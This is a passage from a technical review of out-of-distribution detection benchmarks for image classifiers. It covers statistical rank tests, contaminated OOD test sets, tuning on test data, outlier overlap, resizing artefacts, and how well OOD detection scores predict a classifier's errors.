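F = (N − 1)Q / [N(k − 1) − Q]

and comparing it with an F distribution that has k − 1 and (k − 1)(N − 1) degrees of freedom.

OpenOOD v1.5 has a near-OOD and a far-OOD average for each of four ID datasets, which gives eight blocks if each average counts separately. The ten detectors from the opening CIFAR-10 table have the following mean AUROC ranks across these blocks.

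| Method | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| KNN | 4.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 4.4 |
| ReAct | 4.4 |
| Maximum logit | 4.5 |
| ASH | 5.0 |
| Energy | 5.1 |
| ViM | 5.1 |
| MSP | 5.8 |
| ODIN | 7.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.5 |

These ranks give Q = 22.4 and F = 3.2. The 5% critical value for F is about 2.0, so the test rejects the hypothesis that all ten methods are equally good. But this result comes almost entirely from plain Mahalanobis. Without it, F drops to 0.9, which is no more than chance would produce.

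A significant Friedman test only establishes that some methods differ. The critical difference shows how far apart two mean ranks must be before the test can separate that pair:

CD = q · √[k(k + 1)/(6N)]

The multiplier q corrects for comparing many pairs at once and is 3.16 for ten methods at the 5% level. With eight blocks, the square root is 1.51, so CD is 4.8, more than half the largest possible difference of nine ranks. In the OpenOOD results, only four of the 45 pairs are that far apart. KNN, relative Mahalanobis, ReAct and maximum logit are each better than plain Mahalanobis, and the test cannot establish the order of any other pair.

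The remaining methods may still differ in performance, because a test with eight blocks has little power and could easily miss a difference of two or three ranks. Ranks, like win counts, ignore the size of each win.

Conover's test with Holm's correction usually separates more pairs. Conover's procedure estimates the standard error from how consistent the ranks are between blocks:

SE = √{ [k(k + 1)/(6N)] · [N(k − 1) − Q] / [(N − 1)(k − 1)] }

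When the blocks largely agree, Q is high and the standard error is low. Dividing the gap between two mean ranks by this error gives a p-value for each pair. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that pair and all remaining pairs count as unresolved.

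Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier group the methods by linking every two that the test cannot separate. In a group, every method is linked to every other, and no further method can be added without breaking this rule. Their worked example compares six scores for distinguishing a CIFAR-10 classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes, using 15 blocks from five runs of each of three training methods.

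| Score | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| GEN | 1.67 |
| Learned confidence | 2.20 |
| MSP | 3.07 |
| CTM | 3.93 |
| fDBD | 4.60 |
| Energy | 5.53 |

The top group contains GEN and learned confidence. Another group contains MSP and learned confidence, because the test finds a significant difference between MSP and GEN but not between learned confidence and either of them. Groups of statistically tied methods can therefore overlap instead of forming neat tiers.

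The choice of standard error affects which methods fall in the top group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier print the simpler formula √[k(k + 1)/(6N)], which gives 0.68 here. With that value and Holm's correction, MSP would join the top group. Conover's formula gives 0.44 and keeps MSP out, which matches their published result. On the OpenOOD ranks, even Conover's formula leaves the first nine methods in a single group.

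### Blocks that share classifiers or images

These tests assume that the blocks are independent, which the eight OpenOOD blocks are not. The near-OOD and far-OOD results for an ID dataset come from the same classifiers and the same ID images, so an unusual feature space affects both. The OOD datasets also overlap. They are identical for the two ImageNet benchmarks, and the two CIFAR benchmarks differ only in that each uses the other's ID dataset as a near-OOD set. Textures is in the far-OOD group of all four benchmarks, so a detector that is good at spotting textures is rewarded for it four times.

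If the gap in rank between two methods has a correlation r between any two blocks, the N blocks provide only as much information about their average gap as

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

independent ones. With eight blocks and a correlation of 0.3, this is 2.6. Adding more blocks with the same correlation would never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The actual correlation for OpenOOD is unknown, but ignoring a positive correlation makes the p-values too small. If the near-OOD and far-OOD results merely repeated each other, there would be four blocks and the critical difference would be 6.8. Even KNN's lead of 5.5 ranks over Mahalanobis would then be inconclusive.

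The worked example has the same limitation in a stronger form, since all 15 blocks use CIFAR-10. It suggests that GEN would probably beat MSP again if someone retrained these networks, but it contains no evidence about other datasets. In their main analysis, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier define blocks by ID dataset, OOD dataset, training method and metric, so two blocks can contain the same scores on the same images, summarised by two related metrics. They acknowledge that their tests assume the blocks are exchangeable, meaning interchangeable as evidence.

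Training runs are suitable blocks when the question is about retraining. In the seed experiment by Szyc and colleagues, with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the critical difference for seven methods over ten runs is 2.9 ranks. MSP's mean rank of 1.7 beats Mahalanobis's 5.6 and cosine LOF's 6.7 by more than that, but its lead over KNN, which has a mean rank of 4.5, is slightly smaller than the critical difference. A user who plans to retrain that network and expects inputs like SVHN can therefore rule out Mahalanobis and cosine LOF with some confidence, even though results vary widely between seeds.

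To test whether a gap between methods would hold on new datasets, an analysis should first average each method's results over training runs, so that repeated runs do not count as extra datasets. It should also count datasets that share classifiers or images as one block. Training every OpenOOD network 100 times would give very precise averages, but for only four overlapping in-distribution datasets.

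## Mislabelled test images and tuning choices that change the ranking

More training runs and more datasets cannot correct for mislabelled test images. When a supposedly OOD image shows one of the classifier's classes, even in the background, a detector is right to accept it as in-distribution, but the benchmark records an error. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports such images in all the OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K that it examined. In three of the sets, they made up more than half the images.

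### Categorical and incidental contamination

Researchers make most OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K by taking an existing collection of labelled images and removing the classes that match an ImageNet class. If a matching class stays in, the test set has categorical contamination. Places, a set of scene images, includes hayfields, although hay is an ImageNet class, and lagoons, which ImageNet's seashore and lakeshore classes cover. The largest group in Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, is fungi, which largely overlaps with the ImageNet class mushroom.

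Incidental contamination happens when the class is new but a particular image also contains a known object. A picture of the sky may include a plane, and a picture of a table knife often includes a plate. In Textures, the "striped" images often show zebras. Comparing class names cannot reveal these cases, so someone has to look at the images.

Class names are also an unreliable guide to categorical contamination. ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K, is a popular source of OOD classes. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and a class in one collection can be a broader or narrower version of a class in the other. Some overlaps do not appear in the WordNet hierarchy. WordNet does not place "police dog" above or below any other dog class, but most of the police dogs in the photographs are German shepherds, an ImageNet-1K class.

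Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random images from each dataset, set aside the unclear cases, and calculated the share of the rest that showed an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

| Test set | Images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
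| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

The sampling error is at most about five points either way, far too small to explain the difference between Places and iNaturalist plants. The two Textures rows suggest that most of that dataset's contamination is outside the classes that obviously overlap with ImageNet. An earlier group had removed the classes bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled, which match ImageNet's bubble, honeycomb, spider web and spiral, but a fifth of the remaining images still contained ID objects.

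### How contamination changes the scores

Suppose a share p of the images labelled OOD are contaminants. A detector accepts a share F of the true OOD images and a share C of the contaminants. Among n test images, it accepts F(1 − p)n true OOD images and Cpn contaminants. Dividing the total by n gives

measured FPR = (1 − p) × F + p × C

A perfect detector accepts no true OOD images, so F = 0. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of ID images, so C is also 95% if the contaminants resemble ordinary ID images. In Species, where p = 0.57, its measured FPR@95 is then 0.57 × 95%, or about 54%. A reader unaware of the contamination would conclude that the detector misses more than half of all OOD images.

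Contamination can also put two detectors in the wrong order. The figures below are invented, again with p = 0.57.

| | True OOD accepted | Contaminants accepted | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 20% | 95% | 62.8% |
| Detector B | 40% | 50% | 45.7% |

Detector A is better at both tasks, since it accepts fewer true OOD images and more of the images with known objects, yet B appears to win by 17 points. In general, A loses its lead when

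p × (C_A − C_B) > (1 − p) × (F_B − F_A)

At this level of contamination, detector A's 20-point lead on true OOD images is cancelled out if it accepts about 15 percentage points more of the contaminants than detector B. On iNaturalist plants, where 2.5% of the images are contaminants, no difference in the share of contaminants accepted could reverse a lead that large.

Real detectors show a milder version of this effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured FPR@95 on the original samples and again after removing the images that contained ID objects. These are their results for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

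| Test set | Detector | Original sample | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Places | Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Species | Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Mahalanobis gained more than MSP on both datasets. On Places, its lead grew from 1.2 points to 7.9. Solving the formula for C suggests that Mahalanobis accepted about 76% of the contaminants in Places and MSP about 73%. These values are approximate because the original sample includes the unclear images. Contamination shrank the lead to 3.2 points because true OOD images made up only about 40% of the sample, and reduced it by another 2.0 because Mahalanobis accepted more of the contaminants than MSP.

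Cleaning the test images changed the overall order of the detectors little. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 11 detectors on this network, and the rankings before and after cleaning have a ρ of about 0.94 on Places and 0.96 on Species. Energy replaced ViM as the best detector on Places, but only by one image out of 153. For detectors that share a network, contamination seems to obscure the size of a lead more often than it reverses a large lead.

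Comparisons between networks are more vulnerable to mislabelled test images, because a stronger network recognises more of the known objects in them. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat, with oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet class, and a vision transformer confidently classified the image as one, so MSP accepted it and the benchmark counted an error. A ResNet-50 classified the same image as a squirrel monkey with low confidence, so MSP flagged it, which the benchmark counted as a success.

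Rozumnyi and colleagues repeated the comparison on EVA02-L with the images left after the audit. The best detector's FPR@95 fell on all 11 datasets, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%. A different detector ranked first on seven of them, but the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, so sampling error may account for some of the changes.

### SSB-hard in the OpenOOD benchmark

SSB-hard matters most for published rankings. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues average it with NINCO to get the near-OOD score for ImageNet-1K, so images with known objects account for about a fifth of that score. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* still reported results on both datasets in 2026.

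AUROC is an average over OOD images, so it divides in the same way as FPR:

measured AUROC = (1 − p) × AUROC on true OOD images + p × AUROC on contaminants

A detector that treated contaminants like other ID images would score 50% on them. On SSB-hard, with p = 0.416, such a detector would have a measured AUROC of 58.4 + 20.8 = 79.2% if it separated the true OOD images perfectly. EVA02-L with ViM reaches 92.7%. Even with perfect separation of the true OOD images, it would have to rank the contaminants as more anomalous than ordinary ID images in about 82% of comparisons to reach that score. Part of its score therefore comes from rejecting images that contain known classes. Some of these rejections may be reasonable in practice, because the known object can be small and the main subject unfamiliar, but they are errors under the benchmark's definition.

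Contamination might also explain why centroid–MSP beat MSP by 3.5 AUROC points on NINCO but lost by 2.9 on SSB-hard. If centroid–MSP also led by 3.5 points on the true OOD images in SSB-hard, an AUROC 12 points lower than MSP's on the contaminants would produce the reversal. The two published averages are not enough to tell whether this happened, but scoring both methods on a cleaned sample would settle it.

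If a paper reports a separate result for each test set, readers can spot the risk from the sets' names. A lead that appears only on Places, Species or the two SSB sets is suspect. Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 images that remained after their audit and recommend reporting results on them alongside the original benchmarks, so researchers can check their rankings with little extra work.

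### How researchers built cleaner test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that software cannot do the cleaning, because a program that could find every ID object in a difficult test set would already be the detector that the test set is meant to evaluate. They built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", by hand. Of its 64 classes, 35 come from Species. The rest come from collections of food, scenes, nursing-home objects and other subjects, or from new searches of websites such as Flickr.

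They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological sources. They excluded any image that matched even one of the keywords attached to an ImageNet class. This ruled out Sumatran orangutans, which match the keyword "orangutan", although the same ImageNet class also lists the Latin name of the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals were acceptable because they have no external ears, unlike sea lions, which are an ImageNet class.

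Bitterwolf and colleagues then inspected every image themselves. To help them remember the thousand classes, they were shown the five that a vision transformer ranked as most likely for each image. They removed images that were ambiguous, contained a partly visible ID object or lacked the OOD object itself, such as a photograph of animal tracks. The suggestions could have biased the selection, because they draw attention to ID objects that a classifier already recognises, so images containing objects it misses may have stayed in the dataset.

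ImageNet-OOD, which William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky released in 2023, takes its 31,802 images from ImageNet-21K and aims to test semantic shift. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that its makers also inspected every image for ID objects, but point out that both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD include OOD images from outside the process that produced ImageNet-1K. Differences in style or resolution can therefore still reveal which images are OOD.

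Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids most of this problem by taking its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. ReImageNet, a 2026 project, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed these images one by one. Two annotators worked independently with several kinds of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
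- the results of a reverse image search
- the original label
- the ImageNet classes that looked most similar to a vision–language model
- the classes that people often confuse with the original label

When the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and an image received a verdict only if all three agreed. The table groups the outcomes by how ReImageNet had marked the images.

| Verdict | Marked "no ImageNet-1k class" | Marked "uncertain" | Total |
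|---|---|---|---|
| OOD, with a specific new label | 205 | 450 | 655 (25.2%) |
| Contains an ID object | 197 | 765 | 962 (37.0%) |
| Ambiguous, left out | 72 | 908 | 980 (37.7%) |
| All | 474 | 2,123 | 2,597 |

Only the 655 images in the first row entered the benchmark. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. The review also shows that people find it hard to judge whether an image contains an object from any ImageNet class. ReImageNet's annotators had placed 474 images outside all thousand classes, but the new annotators found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of them. Contamination rates from any single audit, including the one by Bitterwolf and colleagues, are therefore subject to some error of judgement as well as sampling error.

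The 655 images passed through the same web searches and human checks as the ID images, so a detector cannot separate the two groups by source, as it might if one came from a wildlife website and the other from a general search. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that other differences in appearance can remain, but the shared origin makes class the main difference. It may also make detection harder, because ImageNet's training images came from similar searches and probably contain similar mistakes. A classifier trained on pictures of tayras labelled as weasels has learned to classify tayras as weasels.

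The review also exposed an error in the ID data of other benchmarks. A benchmark that uses the whole validation set as ID data counts these 655 images, 1.3% of the total, as ID. The standard threshold lets a detector flag 5% of the images labelled ID, and for a perfect detector, just over a quarter of those flagged images would really be OOD. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the 655 images from their ID data, along with the 980 ambiguous ones.

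### Whether harder test sets are more representative

Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder than the other test sets for all eight classifiers in the main comparison, but it may not resemble the inputs that a deployed system will receive. It consists of mislabelled images that ImageNet's checkers missed, and 358 of the 655 show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. It is therefore a good test for a user who expects near misses of this kind, but it provides no evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

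NINCO has a similar limitation. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose its classes to be varied and difficult, and they note that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might appear after deployment. ImageNet-O consists of out-of-distribution images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. Its difficulty therefore partly reflects that network's weaknesses, and it favours scores that do not depend on confidence.

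Test images can also be hard because nobody could tell what they show. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested for this with NegLabel, a method for vision–language models. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the ID classes and with a list of other words, and flags the image as OOD when the ID names account for too little of the total similarity. When the list contained the correct names of the 522 concepts in Fi-ImageNet-1k, eight models accepted an average of 13.8% of the OOD images as ID. Most of the images therefore contain enough information to be identified as OOD.

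A real user does not know the correct names in advance. The next table compares two lists a user could make, one of WordNet terms chosen to be far from the ID names and one of GPT-5.4's suggestions for close relatives of each ID class. The figures are FPR@95 averaged over the eight models.

| Test set | WordNet terms | Close relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% |
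| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% |

The list of close relatives is 16 points better on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest dataset, but 39 points worse on one of the easiest. A developer who tested only on Fi-ImageNet-1k would choose this list and get much worse results on easy cases. Combining the lists gives the lowest average over the other 13 datasets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, at 46.8%, though WordNet terms alone are almost as good at 47.2%.

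Some realistic inputs are much simpler than anything in these collections, and a detector that can tell a fur seal from a sea lion may still accept them. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 synthetic tests, including plain black, white and grey images like those a broken or covered camera might produce. They counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of its images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black image, while MSP accepted none.

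### Tuning on the OOD test data

Even with perfect labels, a benchmark can favour a method whose developers tuned its settings on the test data. Liang, Li and Srikant tuned ODIN's settings on images held out from each OOD test set. This prevents the settings from fitting quirks of the remaining test images, but it still tailors them to the kind of OOD image in the test, and a user seldom knows which kind to expect.

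Choosing a detector's settings on the same images used for its final score gives it a second advantage. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and their measured AUROCs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best-scoring setting will look about 0.9 points better than it is, on average. The bias is usually smaller than this because all the settings are scored on the same images, so their errors are correlated, but many published gaps between detectors are smaller than even this reduced bias.

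The separate validation images in OpenOOD v1.5 remove most of this advantage. Zhang and colleagues also use them to decide which version of a network to keep during training. These images still come from OpenImage-O and Tiny ImageNet, which also supply test images. The classes differ, but a setting that works because of the style or resolution of the source could also work on the test images for the same reason.

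Researchers still tune detectors on test data. For NegLabel, Rozumnyi and colleagues used 5,000 WordNet terms instead of the default 10,000 because the shorter list did better on Fi-ImageNet-1k for seven of the eight models. For EOE, which uses a language model to suggest likely OOD classes, they chose the prompt that did best of three on the same dataset. That prompt has an FPR@95 of 70.2% there, compared with 83.4% for the worst prompt. On Places, however, it is 12.5 points worse than the prompt that came last on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

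Rozumnyi and colleagues disclose these choices, and because they claim that the dataset is hard, using settings that favour the detectors makes their claim more cautious. In a paper proposing EOE or NegLabel, the same choices would make the method appear to perform better than it does.

An alternative is to tune without real OOD images. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a detector called LogitGap, which measures how far the largest logit stands above the next ones. With the logits sorted so that z₁ is the largest, and the sign set so that a higher score is more anomalous, the score is

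S(x) = −[(z₁ − z₂) + … + (z₁ − z_N)] / (N − 1)

If N includes every class, the order of the images depends on the gap between the top logit and the average logit, much as it does for ODIN at a high temperature. A smaller N leaves out the lowest logits, which Liang, Hou and colleagues consider mostly noise. To choose N, they take at most 100 ID images and create artificial outliers by blending their features and adding random noise. They then pick the N for which the average of the second to N-th logits is highest on the outliers relative to the ID images. This keeps the test sets out of the tuning, but the chosen N will suit real OOD images only if those images affect the logits much as the artificial outliers do.

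A paper's explanation of where its settings came from can show whether they were tuned on the test sets. A different setting for each OOD dataset is a strong warning sign. Another is a chart comparing performance on the test sets at several settings, if the main results use the best one and the paper doesn't mention validation data.

### Outlier training data that overlaps with the test classes

Methods such as outlier exposure, which train on examples of what to reject, can gain an unfair advantage when those examples share classes with the OOD test set. If both include apples, for example, the classifier only has to recognise a class it has already seen. Zhang and colleagues found this overlap in the first release of OpenOOD and say it turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

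For the CIFAR benchmarks in OpenOOD version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove 203 related to CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The remaining 597 classes supply the training outliers. For ImageNet-200, the outliers come from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes. They provide no outlier data for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to choose outliers that don't overlap with the test classes.

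In the audit of SSB-hard, about 42% of the images contained an object from one of the thousand ImageNet-1K classes, and 800 of those classes are in the outlier training data for ImageNet-200. Many of the test images therefore probably show classes that outlier exposure has trained on, even though the class names do not overlap. This could explain part of outlier exposure's lead on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-200. A comparison on NINCO alone would be fairer, since NINCO excludes all thousand classes.

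A related concern is that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K have seen labelled examples of many classes that later serve as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how pretraining changed results between NINCO classes that appear in ImageNet-21K and those that do not, so this overlap does not seem to explain why pretrained networks do better on NINCO.

A paper whose method trains on outliers should name the outlier dataset and explain how the test classes were removed from it. Comparing class names alone can miss incidental overlap between the outlier images and the test images. Another useful check is whether the method still leads on test sets that do not resemble the training outliers.

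### Resizing artefacts

Contamination tends to make good detectors look worse, but flaws in image processing can hide a detector's weaknesses. CIFAR classifiers take images of 32 × 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink larger photographs before using them as OOD data. Liang, Li and Srikant tested ODIN on shrunken versions of Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN, which later papers call TIN-R and LSUN-R. Zhang and colleagues excluded both from OpenOOD v1.5 because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial.

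Such artefacts can arise when software shrinks an image without smoothing it first. Reducing a photograph from 256 × 256 to 32 × 32 pixels by keeping every eighth pixel in each direction discards 63 of every 64 pixels. Smooth edges become jagged, and fine textures turn into patterns that were not in the original scene. Averaging each block of 8 × 8 pixels avoids most of the damage. If only the OOD images have jagged edges, a detector can separate them from CIFAR images without using what the images show.

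The affected sets appear in older papers as LSUN-R, TIN-R, "LSUN (resize)" and "TinyImageNet (resize)". Near-perfect results on them should count for little if the same detector does much worse on other OOD data. Researchers can check a new dataset for the problem by shrinking large photographs of CIFAR-10 classes with the same software. A detector that flags an ordinary truck as OOD after this treatment is responding to the resizing.

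## Whether a high benchmark score shows that a safety monitor works

With sound test images and fair tuning, a benchmark measures how well a detector separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A safety monitor has to stop outputs that nobody should act on. To conclude that the top-ranked detector will do this, a user has to assume that harmful outputs come mainly from OOD inputs and that the detector responds to novelty rather than to some other feature that accompanies it in the test. The user must also assume that the detector misses few cases without raising too many false alarms, and that someone can set its threshold before knowing what inputs will arrive.

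### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, whatever distribution the input comes from. They call an input x out-of-model-scope if the classifier f gets it wrong:

f(x) ≠ Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the correct answer

Whether an image is out of scope depends on the classifier, while whether it is OOD depends only on the task and the training data. An ID image that the classifier mislabels is out of scope but not OOD. An image of a new class is always both, because every label the classifier could give is wrong.

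Their experiments use "OOD" more broadly than most image benchmarks do. They paired each of three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine OOD test sets, for a total of 27 pairs. For each ID dataset, three test sets contain new classes, three contain known classes with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contain adversarial attacks, which are images altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Testing each pair with a DenseNet and a ResNet gives 54 test cases.

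Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels. In the 18 cases with new classes, its median recall on the classifier's errors was just under 93%. All the errors it missed were on ID images. Its recall was lower for covariate shifts and attacks.

The 93% figure depends heavily on how many OOD images the test contains. If a share π of the inputs show new classes and the classifier mislabels a share e of the ID inputs, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of the errors:

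R = π / [π + (1 − π)e]

The table applies the formula to the DenseNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose accuracies of 93% and 73% come from Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), who used the same networks in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Errors caught, CIFAR-10 | Errors caught, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.5% | 78.7% |
| 10% | 61.3% | 29.2% |
| 1% | 12.6% | 3.6% |
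| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

If one input in a thousand is OOD, even a perfect OOD detector leaves nearly all of the classifier's errors uncaught. The detector could still be worth having, because an error on an unfamiliar object may do more harm than confusing two similar known classes. Whether it is worth having depends on the consequences of each error, which AUROC does not measure.

Under covariate shift, a perfect OOD detector also rejects images that the network labels correctly. In an example from Guérin and colleagues, a ResNet correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 55.2% of strongly brightened ones. Given equal numbers of each, a detector that flagged every brightened image and no others would catch 88% of the errors, but 55% of its alarms would be for images the network had labelled correctly.

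### Whether the order of detectors carries over

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: MSP, energy, each of these with ReAct, Mahalanobis, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects inputs whose features fall outside them. They compared every pair across the 54 cases with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, once for OOD detection and once for error detection. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors but did not clearly lead on OOD inputs, and the benefit of ReAct was clearer on errors.

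They conclude that the best OOD detector is not always the best error detector, but they do not count how often the two coincide. Newer results give a rough idea of how far the rankings agree. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) test detectors on a mixture of ID and OOD images. A detector should accept the ID images that the classifier labels correctly and reject everything else. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID and correctly labelled, and recall is the share of all ID images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The F1 score combines them:

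F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For CIFAR-100, they used a ResNet-18 with almost the same accuracy as the one in OpenOOD v1.5. The table lists their F1 scores next to the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for the same ten detectors.

| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Joint F1, near | Far-OOD AUROC | Joint F1, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.91 | 66.62 | 79.77 | 57.41 |
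| MSP | 80.27 | 67.42 | 77.76 | 57.03 |
| ODIN | 79.90 | 65.89 | 79.28 | 56.54 |
| DICE | 79.38 | 65.82 | 80.01 | 57.11 |
| KL matching | 76.56 | 65.52 | 76.24 | 48.90 |
| OpenMax | 76.41 | 64.96 | 79.48 | 55.41 |
| ViM | 74.98 | 59.91 | 81.70 | 55.07 |
| GradNorm | 70.13 | 63.31 | 69.14 | 47.95 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.69 | 56.19 | 69.39 | 47.82 |
| Gram | 51.66 | 53.23 | 73.36 | 46.09 |

The near-OOD ranking changes little (ρ = 0.98), although MSP overtakes energy for first place. On the far-OOD sets, ρ is 0.71 and ViM falls from first to sixth, probably because it detects unfamiliar features, which a misclassified ID image may not have.

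The mix of test images makes the rankings more likely to agree. CIFAR-10, one of the near-OOD sets, supplies about 10,000 OOD images, while the classifier mislabels only about 2,300 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, so the joint score still depends mostly on OOD detection. If OOD inputs were rarer, the score would depend more on detecting the classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-100 images.

### Using two scores at once

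Li, Sha and colleagues propose that a system give each image two scores, one for novelty and one for confidence in the label, and accept the image only if both pass their thresholds. DS-F1 (short for "double scoring" F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves.

Suppose a test has 100 ID images and 50 OOD images, and the system accepts 70 images, of which 60 are ID images it labels correctly, four are ID images it labels incorrectly and six are OOD images. Precision is 60/70, recall is 60/100 and F1 is 70.6%. DS-F1 is the highest F1 across all pairs of thresholds.

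The companion metric, DS-AURC, covers the whole range of thresholds. Coverage is the share of ID images that the system accepts, here 64%. Risk is the share of accepted images that are OOD or mislabelled, here 10/70, or 14.3%. DS-AURC averages the lowest risk achievable at each level of coverage, so a lower value is better.

Adding a second score can never worsen these metrics, because a lenient enough threshold disables either score, so the size of the gain matters more than whether there is one. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, MSP alone has an F1 of 67.42%, and the best second score raises it to only 67.67%. On the far-OOD sets, the best second score is Gram, which raises F1 from 57.03% to 59.16% even though it ranks last of 19 scores when used alone. A detector's own rank can therefore be a poor guide to how much it would improve a system that already checks confidence.

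Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that OOD scores help little with near-OOD images, but DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer and the newest network they tested, is a partial exception. With DINOv3 on ImageNet-1K, adding ReAct to MSP raises the near-OOD F1 from 75.42% to 76.82%, a larger gain than on the far-OOD sets.

Improving the classifier can help more than changing the detector. SURE+, a training recipe from the same paper, raises the near-OOD F1 on CIFAR-100 from 67.42% to 70.67% with MSP alone. An OOD score can also be misleading. Training with CutMix, which pastes parts of images together, improved accuracy and the detection of MNIST digits, but it made the classifier's confidence less useful for finding its mistakes. Ordinary training did better on both joint metrics.

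### What the detector's score responds to

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a deeper objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which is that neither feature-based nor logit-based methods measure the probability that an input comes from another distribution. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes from one another, which need not include what separates them from everything else. Feature-based methods measure an input's distance from the training features, and logit-based methods measure uncertainty about which known label to choose.

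A small demonstration used a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The network reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Dogs and cats look different enough to tell apart, but the network's training had not required it to learn the difference.

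Li, Lu and colleagues ran a larger experiment on ImageNet-1K to measure how much of the error comes from missing information. They trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features, which no real detector has, and used its result to estimate the best possible performance. The classifier still could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from ID data. With the largest network they tested, a DINOv2 transformer with internet-scale pretraining, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points below perfect. A detector such as KNN could exceed this estimate, because it can draw curved boundaries that a linear classifier cannot.

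Much of the remaining error arose because the detector could not pick out the useful information in the features. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD set improved Mahalanobis by more than ten points on average. But the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Someone who does not know which OOD images will appear cannot reliably choose the best directions.

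The experiments on logit-based methods are less conclusive. The methods performed at about chance level on the "striped" class of Textures, but many of those images contain zebras, so accepting them is often correct. In another test, the methods had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating ImageNet-OOD from ID images to which several ImageNet labels apply. This is a failure at OOD detection, but a monitor for errors might still benefit from flagging images on which the classifier is unsure. This behaviour, which Li, Lu and colleagues criticise, can therefore be an advantage under the definition that Guérin and colleagues prefer.

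Li, Lu and colleagues also tested common remedies. They added an "other" class, trained on cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier of keyboards and porcupines. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their new-class test sets for CIFAR-10, though not on MNIST. But it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than ten points. A developer who chose outlier exposure for its benchmark rank could therefore end up with a classifier that makes more errors for the monitor to catch.

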